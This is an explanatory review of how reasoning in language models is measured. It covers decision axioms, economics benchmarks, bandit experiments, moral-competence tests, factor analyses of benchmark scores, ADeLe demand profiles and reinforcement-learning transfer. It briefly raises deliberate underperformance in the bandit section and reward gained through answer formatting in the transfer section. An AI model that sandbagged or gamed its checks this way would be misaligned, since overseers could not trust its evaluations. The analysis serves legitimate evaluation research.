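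Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four axioms. A chooser who satisfies all four maximises expected utility. Completeness requires a preference, or indifference, between any two options. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third. For example, someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 10% chance of $100 should also prefer a 50% chance of $5 to a 5% chance of $100.

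Models from several families complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. In more detailed experiments, the small model Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, went from choosing the guaranteed sum to choosing the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff became larger than that sum. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. Expected utility theory doesn't allow a general aversion to unknown probabilities, though Andrews notes that some people consider this aversion desirable in a system facing real uncertainty.

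Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk, replying with a single token and no written reasoning. The models made transitive or very nearly transitive choices and rejected options that were worse in every respect. But reordering the options or adding a third investment that nobody should want could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These shifts changed the choice only when the model was close to indifferent, so a test with one clearly better option would not have detected them.

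All twelve models were risk-averse to differing degrees, whereas Qwen3-4B had been close to risk-neutral in Tak and colleagues' experiments. The tasks differed, but being able to reason before answering may also have affected the models' attitude to risk. If so, a preference measured from single-token replies would poorly predict what a model does after reasoning at length.

Reasoning doesn't remove every inconsistency. The post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes models that choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, and warns against relying on the highest reasoning settings alone to fix the problem. The mismatch may arise because a question about choice draws attention to the probabilities, while a question about price draws attention to the payoff. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples of people doing the same thing.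 Bigger models may even copy people more closely. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like responses about preferences in experiments designed to document human biases.

### Consistent choices, bad aims

Afriat's theorem guarantees that consistent choices fit some utility function, but it barely restricts which one. A financial adviser that always picked the fund with the highest fees could be consistent, and clients would still be foolish to follow its advice. Many utility functions usually fit the same choices, so a tester often can't tell which aim a model is pursuing.

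Buchanan and Foster showed that a model's aim is easy to change. They fine-tuned an open model (trained it further on a narrow task) and could set its tolerance for risk to chosen levels with high precision. Their method doesn't determine which level is right, because that depends on who is taking the risk. A family with a mortgage may have good reason to refuse a gamble that a large fund should accept, so Qwen3-4B's tendency to maximise the average payoff would be sound for the fund but reckless for the family.

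Prompts can also change the model's aim. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if afraid, it almost never gambled, however favourable the odds. Emotional prompts only modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms. A tester who checked only the axioms could therefore miss a change that would matter a lot to a user.

Andrews cites work by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfied the expected-utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Consistency alone therefore does not make a model's advice good. Later tests by Ajayi and colleagues found substantial remaining incoherence, and researchers still disagree about how far models have stable goals of their own.

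### Choosing for a stated aim

If the prompt states the aim, a choice can be right or wrong. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divides economic decision-making into 64 abilities, mostly from decision theory and game theory. Their later benchmark, *STEER-ME* (2025), adds 58 for markets in which no single buyer or seller can influence prices. Typical tasks are to find the output that earns a firm the most profit or the cheapest way to meet a need. A program fills templates with new numbers, and the wording varies by topic and by whether the problem is about "you", "John" or someone else.

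The 27 models in the published results are old, but their mistakes show why a tester should check which problem a model actually solved. In one task, the model had to find the least expensive way to reach a given level of satisfaction. In 51.2% of its wrong answers, GPT-4o instead solved the more familiar problem of getting the most satisfaction from a fixed budget. In another task, the model had to spread spending over time for a person described as risk-averse, and GPT-4o often used a formula that ignored the risk aversion. Both kinds of answer can look like competent economics to a user who doesn't check them against the original problem.

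The multiple-choice format caused a different difficulty. In one question, John makes leather wallets and has to decide how much capital to add to the 3.3 units he already has. The best addition Δ makes the value of a little more capital equal to its cost. With the numbers in the question, that condition is

1.81 × (3.3 + Δ)^(−0.55) = 2Δ,

which gives Δ ≈ 0.44. GPT-4o never solved for Δ. It worked out the profit for each of the four listed answers and picked the highest.

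Raman and colleagues regard this as a way of bypassing the economic reasoning they wanted to test. But it is sound practical reasoning, since someone with four options and a way to value each should compare them. The models did worse without a list of options, which matters because a real manager has to come up with options as well as compare them. On profit-maximisation questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1% when it had to reason before seeing the options, and guessing would have given 25%. When the models had to answer in their own words, none of those tested was right more than 10% of the time.

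OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. It was the most accurate model on all 13 abilities Raman and colleagues tested it on, including a two-stage profit problem in which the best first decision depends on a later one. Every other model scored close to chance on that problem, which was the hardest in the benchmark. But even o1-preview's accuracy on profit maximisation fell by 15.1% when the correct option was "No other option is correct", which suggests that it too relied partly on the list of options.

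### Working out the best option without taking it

A model can correctly calculate which option is best and then choose another. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a game in which the player tries to get the highest total reward from 50 presses of several buttons. Each button gives random rewards with a different average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing the best button so far earns rewards now, but trying another might reveal a better one.

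A standard rule for this game is to score each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the player presses the button more often, so the rule favours buttons that have given high rewards and buttons the player knows little about. Schmied and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button.

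Gemma's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, Gemma still chose the "greedy" button, the one with the highest score among those it had already tried, in 58% of cases (the paper's introduction gives 64%). It chose the button with the highest score overall in only 21% of cases. These two buttons can differ only when the rule recommends one that the player hasn't yet pressed, so in the greedy cases Gemma had worked out that it should try a new button but then pressed one it had already tried.

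Gemma's reasoning would have earned a high grade on its own, but someone who graded only its presses might have concluded that it did not understand the rule. Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiment with flight recommendations. The gap matters more when a model acts on a user's behalf, because the action affects the user, who may never read the reasoning.

The cause of Gemma's failure is less clear than the label "knowing-doing gap" implies. In a separate experiment, Schmied and colleagues had Gemma try every button once at the start, and it then did almost as well as the standard rule. It could evidently choose well among buttons it had tried, so it mainly had trouble trying new ones. Perhaps the many earlier presses in the prompt made it more likely to repeat them. Smaller models were more prone to repetition. Gemma 2 2B tended to press whichever button appeared most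 often in the history, even if its rewards were low. Nothing in this experiment points to deliberate underperformance, though that would look similar from outside.

Training on the results of choices narrowed the gap. After Schmied and colleagues rewarded Gemma 2 2B for successful actions, it explored more buttons, though still too few. They also trained it at tic-tac-toe, which requires planning because the value of a move depends on how the opponent can reply. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. It needed a list of legal moves in the prompt to do this well, so the training had not reliably taught it which moves were available.

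Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any. Their results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The method would work just as well on current models if the tester knows the best action and records the reasoning and the action separately.

### Moral questions

Moral choices are harder to score because people disagree about the aims as well as the means. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two of them compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of online workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral questions, so no single verdict is correct.

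Combining many people's judgements does not solve this. Suppose three people rank three policies. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that matched the majority on every pair would get a perfect score even though its preferences were intransitive.

A model may also reach a right verdict by imitation, because models are trained on a great deal of moral argument, including the standard dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them. In a February 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). This applies the distinction between a right answer and a properly based one to ethics. UAB Reporter (2026),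 a university news site, describes the tests they propose.

To make recall less useful, testers would write dilemmas that are unlikely to appear in any training text. The article's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers would also change one detail at a time. Some changes should affect the verdict. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Other changes, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday, should not affect it. A model needs to pass both kinds of comparison, because one that condemned every lie would pass the second kind but fail the first.

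This design needs much less moral agreement than an answer key does. People who disagree about whether a particular lie was justified can still agree that the day is irrelevant. They may disagree about other details, such as whether a donor's genetic relationship to a child creates a duty. That is itself a moral question, and a tester who treated either answer as obvious would again be grading the model on its verdicts. Haas and her co-authors also expect the relevant considerations to vary between cultures, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for them.

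Another check is to change the format of the question. The *Nature* article mentions an experiment in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applies GARP to moral choices, such as whether to accept a risk to a few people to save many. This tests whether a model trades off moral considerations consistently. It doesn't require anyone to decide which trade-offs are right, so a model with repugnant but stable priorities would pass.

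Snoswell and colleagues therefore require more than consistency. They say a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Ruling out clearly unreasonable verdicts still takes moral judgement, but people with different moral views can often agree on the extreme cases.

They also argue that most existing tests spare the model the hardest part of the task, which is finding the relevant facts. A typical dilemma is a short paragraph that contains only those facts, whereas an assistant reading a company's email would have to notice that one message in several hundred reveals a danger to customers. Only one of the 69 papers gave models such unfiltered material, and only three tested whether a model recognised that it needed more information before judging.

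Even a model that notices the problem and explains it well may not act accordingly. Snoswell and colleagues think current models' moral understanding is far ahead of their moral behaviour. Twenty-seven of the papers assessed the quality of the models' moral reasoning, but none tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that led to its verdict. If a model says a lie was wrong because it broke a promise, a tester could remove the promise from the story and see whether the verdict changes.

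## Do scores on many tests reveal one reasoning ability?

A model that orders long queues, makes coherent forecasts and chooses well between gambles may be using one ability for all three, or it may have three abilities that improved at the same time. Psychologists have long argued about the same question in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the debate to 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explained the pattern. Researchers now apply his methods to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

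### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. This invented example has four models and two tests.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 |

Models that do better at logic mostly do better at maths too, although B and C swap places. A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. Both columns have a mean of 50. Multiplying each model's difference from the logic mean by its difference from the maths mean and adding the results gives 900 − 100 − 100 + 900 = 1,600. The squared differences in each column add up to 2,000, so the correlation is 1,600/2,000 = 0.8.

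Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. Here it is simply the average of the two scores, which is 20, 50, 50 and 80. The average misses only the swap between B and C. It accounts for 90% of the variation in the table, and the difference between the two scores accounts for the other 10%. With K tests on a common scale that all correlate equally with one another, at a correlation r of zero or more, the first component's share is

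(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

The first component can more easily account for a high share of the variance when there are few tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, its share is 75% with two tests, 60% with five and 54% with twelve. Even two unrelated tests give 50%. To decide whether a component is real, researchers often use parallel analysis. They shuffle each column of scores at random many times and keep the component only if it is larger than the matching component usually is in the shuffled tables.

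Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. When all the correlations between tests equal r, the general factor accounts for a fraction r of the total variation, so the two methods can give 90% and 80% for the same data.

### Four analyses of real models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 early models, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variation, and named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. The reasoning factor is weaker evidence of a separate reasoning ability than its name suggests, because the researchers chose the name after seeing which tasks went together, and it fits only some of those tasks.

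A task's loading measures how strongly it is related to a factor. The arithmetic word problems of GSM8K had a loading of 0.96 on the reasoning factor, and two sets of artificial pattern puzzles had loadings of 0.74 and 0.88. But classifying comments as toxic had a loading of 0.83, while the two tasks that Burnell and colleagues had labelled as deductive reasoning had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28. The researchers suggest that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models, although a Bayesian analysis gave similar factors.

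Instruction tuning provides some further evidence that the factors are distinct. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), which would be hard to explain if both measured a single ability. However, some of the increase in reasoning scores may come from understanding what a task requires, which helps on a reasoning test but is different from reasoning.

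In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 12 tests and a much larger sample of 591 models. They found a general factor, which accounts for 66% of the variation according to Krakauer, and a smaller factor combining specialist knowledge with reading and writing, but no separate factor for reasoning. The sample is less varied than 591 unrelated models would be, because public collections contain many modified copies of the same few models. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters (adjustable weights), but models with different names can still share an origin.

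*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The highest figure, 90%, comes from Krakauer, who used principal components analysis on 19 models with complete scores on five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

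| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Reasoning, comprehension, language modelling | 82% for all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General, plus knowledge and reading | 66% for the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | General | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | General | 90% |

All four teams found that models good at one test tend to be good at others, so their results conflict less than the table suggests. Even Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, and their reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, so models' abilities seem to correlate at least as strongly as people's.

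The results depend on the choice of tests. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, only nine models had complete scores and the first component's share dropped to 62%. The correlation between MMLU-Pro and programming was just 0.04. Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. Ilić and Gignac count HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, as a test of fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues classified it as a test of domain knowledge, but found that its scores grouped with those on comprehension tests.

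The general component also isn't specific to reasoning. In Krakauer's analysis, all five tests have almost the same weight (0.44 to 0.46), so a model's score on the component is nearly its average score across the tests. MMLU, which mainly measures knowledge, has the largest weight.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also analysed models from different periods separately, using four of the tests. The first component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven models from the next six months, and 64% for four later models. He suggests that developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, which raised scores across the tests together, and then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

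The 64% is very weak evidence. With only four models, unrelated tests often look related by chance, and random scores on four tests would typically give a first component of roughly 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The earlier decline is better supported, because the share on the five-test battery fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each.

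Even without specialisation, the factor could appear to weaken because the tests had become too easy. As models approach full marks on a test, the differences between their scores shrink and depend more on chance, which weakens the test's correlations with other tests. Krakauer notes that several of these benchmarks were close to saturation.

To look for specialisation, Krakauer subtracted the general component from the scores and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which improving a model in one area weakens it in another.

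But subtracting the component creates negative correlations by itself. The component is nearly an average of the five scores, so each model's remainders must nearly add up to zero, and if one is positive, others have to be negative. Five remainders of similar size would have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if no model had gained one skill at the expense of another, and the average Krakauer found was −0.24. The pairings that remain positive are more interesting, because GSM8K and MATH fall into different groups even though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Even so, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next.

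### Why a factor need not be an ability

Suppose that two skills have nothing to do with each other, such as ordering people in a queue and recalling capital cities. Both improve with training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Write the scores as

queue score = C + Q
capitals score = C + R,

where C is the contribution of compute, and Q and R are the contributions of things that affect only one skill. Let C have a variance of 4 across models, let Q and R each have a variance of 1, and let all three be independent. Each score then has a variance of 5, of which 4 is shared, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation.

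That is the same percentage as in Krakauer's five-test analysis, even though the two skills here share no common ability. Models trained with more compute are better at both. Among models trained with the same compute, you could not predict the capitals score from the queue score, and teaching a model to order queues better would not necessarily improve its geography.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Psychologists have proposed several ways the pattern could arise without such a capacity. In Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory, each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. Other theories hold that separate abilities help one another develop. For language models, overlapping training text could have a similar effect, and so could developers'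 efforts to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

The analysis can also miss a capacity that exists, because correlations depend entirely on differences between models. If every model in the sample could apply the rule "if p then q, and p, so q" perfectly, that ability would not contribute to any factor, however often the models used it. And because a factor describes how models differ, it may not correspond to anything inside any one of them.

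Krakauer partly addresses the possibility that scores on different tests are correlated only because models improved at everything over time. He fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% of the variation (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond). With its effect removed, models that were good for their date at one test were usually good for their date at the others. All ten correlations between the five tests were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, which parallel analysis confirmed was far more than chance would produce.

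This rules out release date, or at least a steady trend over time, as the whole explanation. But a developer may release a large model and a small one on the same day. Suppose release date accounts for half of the variance due to compute in the example. Removing it leaves a shared variance of 2 and separate variances of 1, so the correlation falls only from 0.8 to 0.67 and the first component from 90% to 83%, even though the two skills are as unrelated as before.

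Model size could plausibly be such a hidden cause. Burnell and colleagues found that larger models tended to score higher on all three factors, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.70. Ilić and Gignac also found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. Stricter tests would be to compare models with the same size, training data and release date, or to train a model on one kind of reasoning and see whether it improves at others.

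### Profiling one model at a time

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, object that factors depend on which models are in the sample. They point out that Burnell and colleagues found different factors from Ilić and Gignac only months apart, and that new models keep arriving. They propose comparing a model with the demands of the questions instead of with other models, an approach they first described in a 2025 preprint. They call the resulting collection of questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

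Each question gets a rating from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A separate rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer. For example, in one kind of puzzle, the solver is told how five groups, A to E, overlap and has to work out what follows about A and E. This puzzle might get a 4 for logical reasoning but a 0 for understanding other minds.

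The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. But Zhou and colleagues did not calibrate the scales by testing people, and one of their own examples doesn't fit the rule. They suggest that a well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds can solve it.

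OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale, so that a failure is less likely to be due to another demand. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level and define its ability as the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

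For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 question would lower that percentage to below 40%, but it would not change the success rate at each level or the ability estimate. This is the method's main advantage over accuracy, which depends on how many hard questions a test contains.

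An ability level still summarizes performance, so like accuracy, it does not distinguish random slips from consistent failures or show whether success depends on the wording. Levels above 5 deserve particular caution because the collection has no ratings above 5, and the shape of the curve depends partly on an artificial point that sets success at level 20 to zero.

Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning were clearly better in models trained to reason at length. This pattern suggests that reasoning and knowledge can improve separately, whereas a single general factor would imply that they improve together. Understanding of other minds was also better in the reasoning models, though the preprint includes a warning that only about 300 questions tested it. The newest of the 15 models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and their success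 rates were well above zero even at level 5, so measuring current models would require many harder questions.

### Do the profiles predict anything?

If the demand ratings capture what makes questions hard for a model, they should help predict which new questions it will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict success from the ratings. The program's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and always ranking the two questions correctly would score 1.

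The average across models was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts the method's accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The paper gives 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but that figure measures discrimination, not the percentage of correct predictions.

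In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues compared the 18 scales with a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5, which they also had GPT-4o give each question. On familiar tasks, predictions from the single rating scored 0.73, well below the full method's 0.84. On entirely new benchmarks, where prediction is hardest, they scored about 0.70, which is four-fifths of the way from guessing to the full method's 0.75. Most of the predictive success on new benchmarks therefore seems to come from measuring roughly how difficult a question is, and much less from identifying whether it demands logic, knowledge or something else.

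The prediction program uses the demand ratings without the ability levels. Its success supports the claim that the ratings contain useful information about difficulty, but is only indirect evidence that a model has, say, a logical reasoning ability of 4.3.

These results all depend on ratings by a language model, GPT-4o. To check the ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each question and discussing any large disagreements. GPT-4o's average agreement with their consensus was 0.86, on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Before the discussions, the human raters' agreement with each other was 0.83. People outside the project might interpret the scales differently.

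GPT-4o had the most predictable results of the 15 models, even when DeepSeek-V3 or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rated the questions' difficulty instead of GPT-4o. The main reason therefore cannot be that GPT-4o rates questions as hard when it would fail them itself. Predictions based on DeepSeek's ratings were almost as good as those based on GPT-4o's, and those based on Llama's were moderately worse. The method does not need one particular rater, although different language models may share mistakes about what makes a question hard.

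The abilities are difficult to separate because most questions require several at once. Questions that require logical reasoning usually also require abstraction, and the ratings for the two correlate above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by discarding questions, and the science example above used fewer than a quarter of the collection.

Bayesian triangulation infers a model's abilities from its results on questions with different demands. The tester specifies how abilities and demands combine to produce success, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which abilities would best explain the results. Suppose a question needs both memory and inference, and a model succeeds exactly when it has both. If the model has an independent 50% chance of having each, a failure raises the probability that it lacks inference from 1/2 to 2/3. If it then passes a question that needs only memory, a lack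 of inference is the only remaining explanation for the failure. This conclusion may be wrong if the abilities don't combine as the tester assumed. Zhou and colleagues say such methods are hard to use on a large scale because experts must build the statistical model and label the questions.

### Do tests of reasoning measure reasoning?

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure. The demand ratings offer one way to check this. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the average demand on every unrelated scale is below 2.

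None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. One set of civil service examination questions, meant to test logical reasoning, was by these criteria sensitive to knowledge of applied and social science instead. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time were sensitive to everyday knowledge. OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, did better because it was sensitive to logical reasoning and abstraction, as its designers intended, but it was also sensitive to attention and to picking out relevant information. A separate check of 20 more benchmarks that other researchers had used to study reasoning found similar problems.

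A benchmark that fails these criteria may still suit a particular use. One with only level 4 logic questions would fail the sensitivity condition because its levels don't vary, but it could still show whether a model can handle logic at that level. An unrelated demand does no harm if the model meets it easily, so a question that requires secondary-school chemistry can be a good test of logic for a model that knows chemistry at graduate level.

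Differences in demand help explain why one model can seem to reason well on one test and badly on another. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of an olympiad mathematics benchmark, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder half of the olympiad benchmark. Researchers have described all four as reasoning tests. The typical GSM8K question has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logic, while the harder olympiad problems have demands of about 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems but more scientific knowledge, so a low score on it may not be due to poor reasoning.

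Zhou and colleagues conclude that we should ask how much language models reason, not whether they do. They think this resolves the conflict between a 2022 claim that models were capable of complex reasoning and a 2025 claim that they were incapable of anything beyond trivial reasoning. It resolves at least the conflict about scores, but someone who doubts that models reason at all could accept every ability level and reply that harder problems are also harder to solve by recall or shortcuts.

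Researchers can also check construct validity by testing whether a test correlates more strongly with tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones. Haznitrama and colleagues did this with an adaptation of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Models' scores on the picture version correlated at 0.87 with their scores on ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. The general factor in those benchmarks may therefore leave out an ability that many psychologists consider central to reasoning. However, the correlation with ARC-AGI 2 comes from just six models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

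The picture and text versions of the matrices may also not measure the same thing. People averaged 81% on the pictures and about 44% on the text, while models generally did better on the text. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the two versions do measure the same thing, because abstract reasoning is by definition independent of the form a problem takes. But given these scores, at least one version must be testing something besides abstract reasoning. For the models, a likely candidate is the ability to see what is in the picture.

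Even the answer format affected the results. When the text puzzles came with eight possible answers, Grok 4 Fast solved 69.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 56.0% and GPT-5 54.0%. When the models had to write the answers to the same puzzles themselves, GPT-5 rose from last place to first with 60.5%, while Grok fell to 55.5% and Claude to 38.5%.

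## Does improving one kind of reasoning improve others?

Scores on different tests can rise together simply because developers used more computing power. A training experiment can rule this out. A researcher takes two copies of a model, trains one on logic puzzles, and tests both on algebra. The copies are otherwise identical, so if the trained one does better, something it learned from the puzzles must also help with algebra.

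A model that scores higher on algebra after training on puzzles may not be reasoning better. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the training algorithm makes the successful answers more likely. A model can earn more reward by reasoning better, but also by putting its answer where the program checks for it, finishing within the length limit, or following instructions more closely. Any of these would raise its algebra score too. The puzzles might also contain some algebra.

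### Ruling out other explanations

Much of an apparent gain in reasoning can come from learning the answer format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Their strict score counted only right answers in a set format, while their lenient score counted right answers in any format. A short period of training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score changed much less. The model had mainly learned the format, which it used in 53.3% of its answers, up from 9.2%. A later run of 2,000 more steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

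One way to check whether a gain comes from better formatting is to use a test on which the original model already formats its answers properly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then used the GSM8K math test for this check. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 83% to 88%, while training the model only to imitate examples resulted in 82%. Formatting can't explain that gain, but the transfer was from one kind of mathematics to another.

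Longer answers give a model more room to calculate, so testers should also compare models at the same output limit. *GlyphBench* (2026) does this for models trained on games, mathematics and code. To limit overlap between training and test content, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model only on puzzles after its initial training on text. The model still improved on hard mathematics problems.

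Researchers also need to compare puzzle training with training that would not be expected to improve mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chat prompts raised mathematics and coding scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, describe work by Shao and colleagues in which even random rewards improved mathematics scores. If training on chat prompts or with random rewards can raise mathematics scores, a similar gain from puzzles is weak evidence that puzzles and mathematics require the same ability. Random rewards helped much less in models outside Alibaba's Qwen family, which most of the following experiments use.

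### Which skills transfer?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models got better at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables unless they trained on those domains directly. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains improved results more on easy tests than on hard ones.

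The researchers continued each run until accuracy levelled off, so that every model had time to adjust to the instructions. They used the same prompt throughout and found similar patterns in both sizes of model. Answers became shorter during training on code, logic and tables, so longer answers do not explain all the gains. The researchers suspect that mathematics, code and science benefit because the models had already read so much about them. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text.

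One comparison gives little evidence about whether training on mathematics improves logical reasoning. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model trained on all six domains, including puzzles of this type, scored 39.4%. The test gives partial credit, so filling in the grid at random should earn more than 1%. The mathematics models probably scored lower than that because they often failed to give an answer in the required form.

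In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy during training, in percentage points. The logic problems are puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
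| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training a model on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars improved its mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Mathematics training improved its logic far less, although the model had more room to improve there. If training had mainly strengthened one general reasoning ability, mathematics training should have helped more with logic. Perhaps almost any training can bring out mathematical skills that the model already has, while the logic puzzles require a method that it has to learn.

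Some of the science gains may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. The model began at about 10% on GPQA, a science test that normally offers four options, so guessing would give 25%. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, which is still below that level. A model that only learned to pick an option every time could have gained more.

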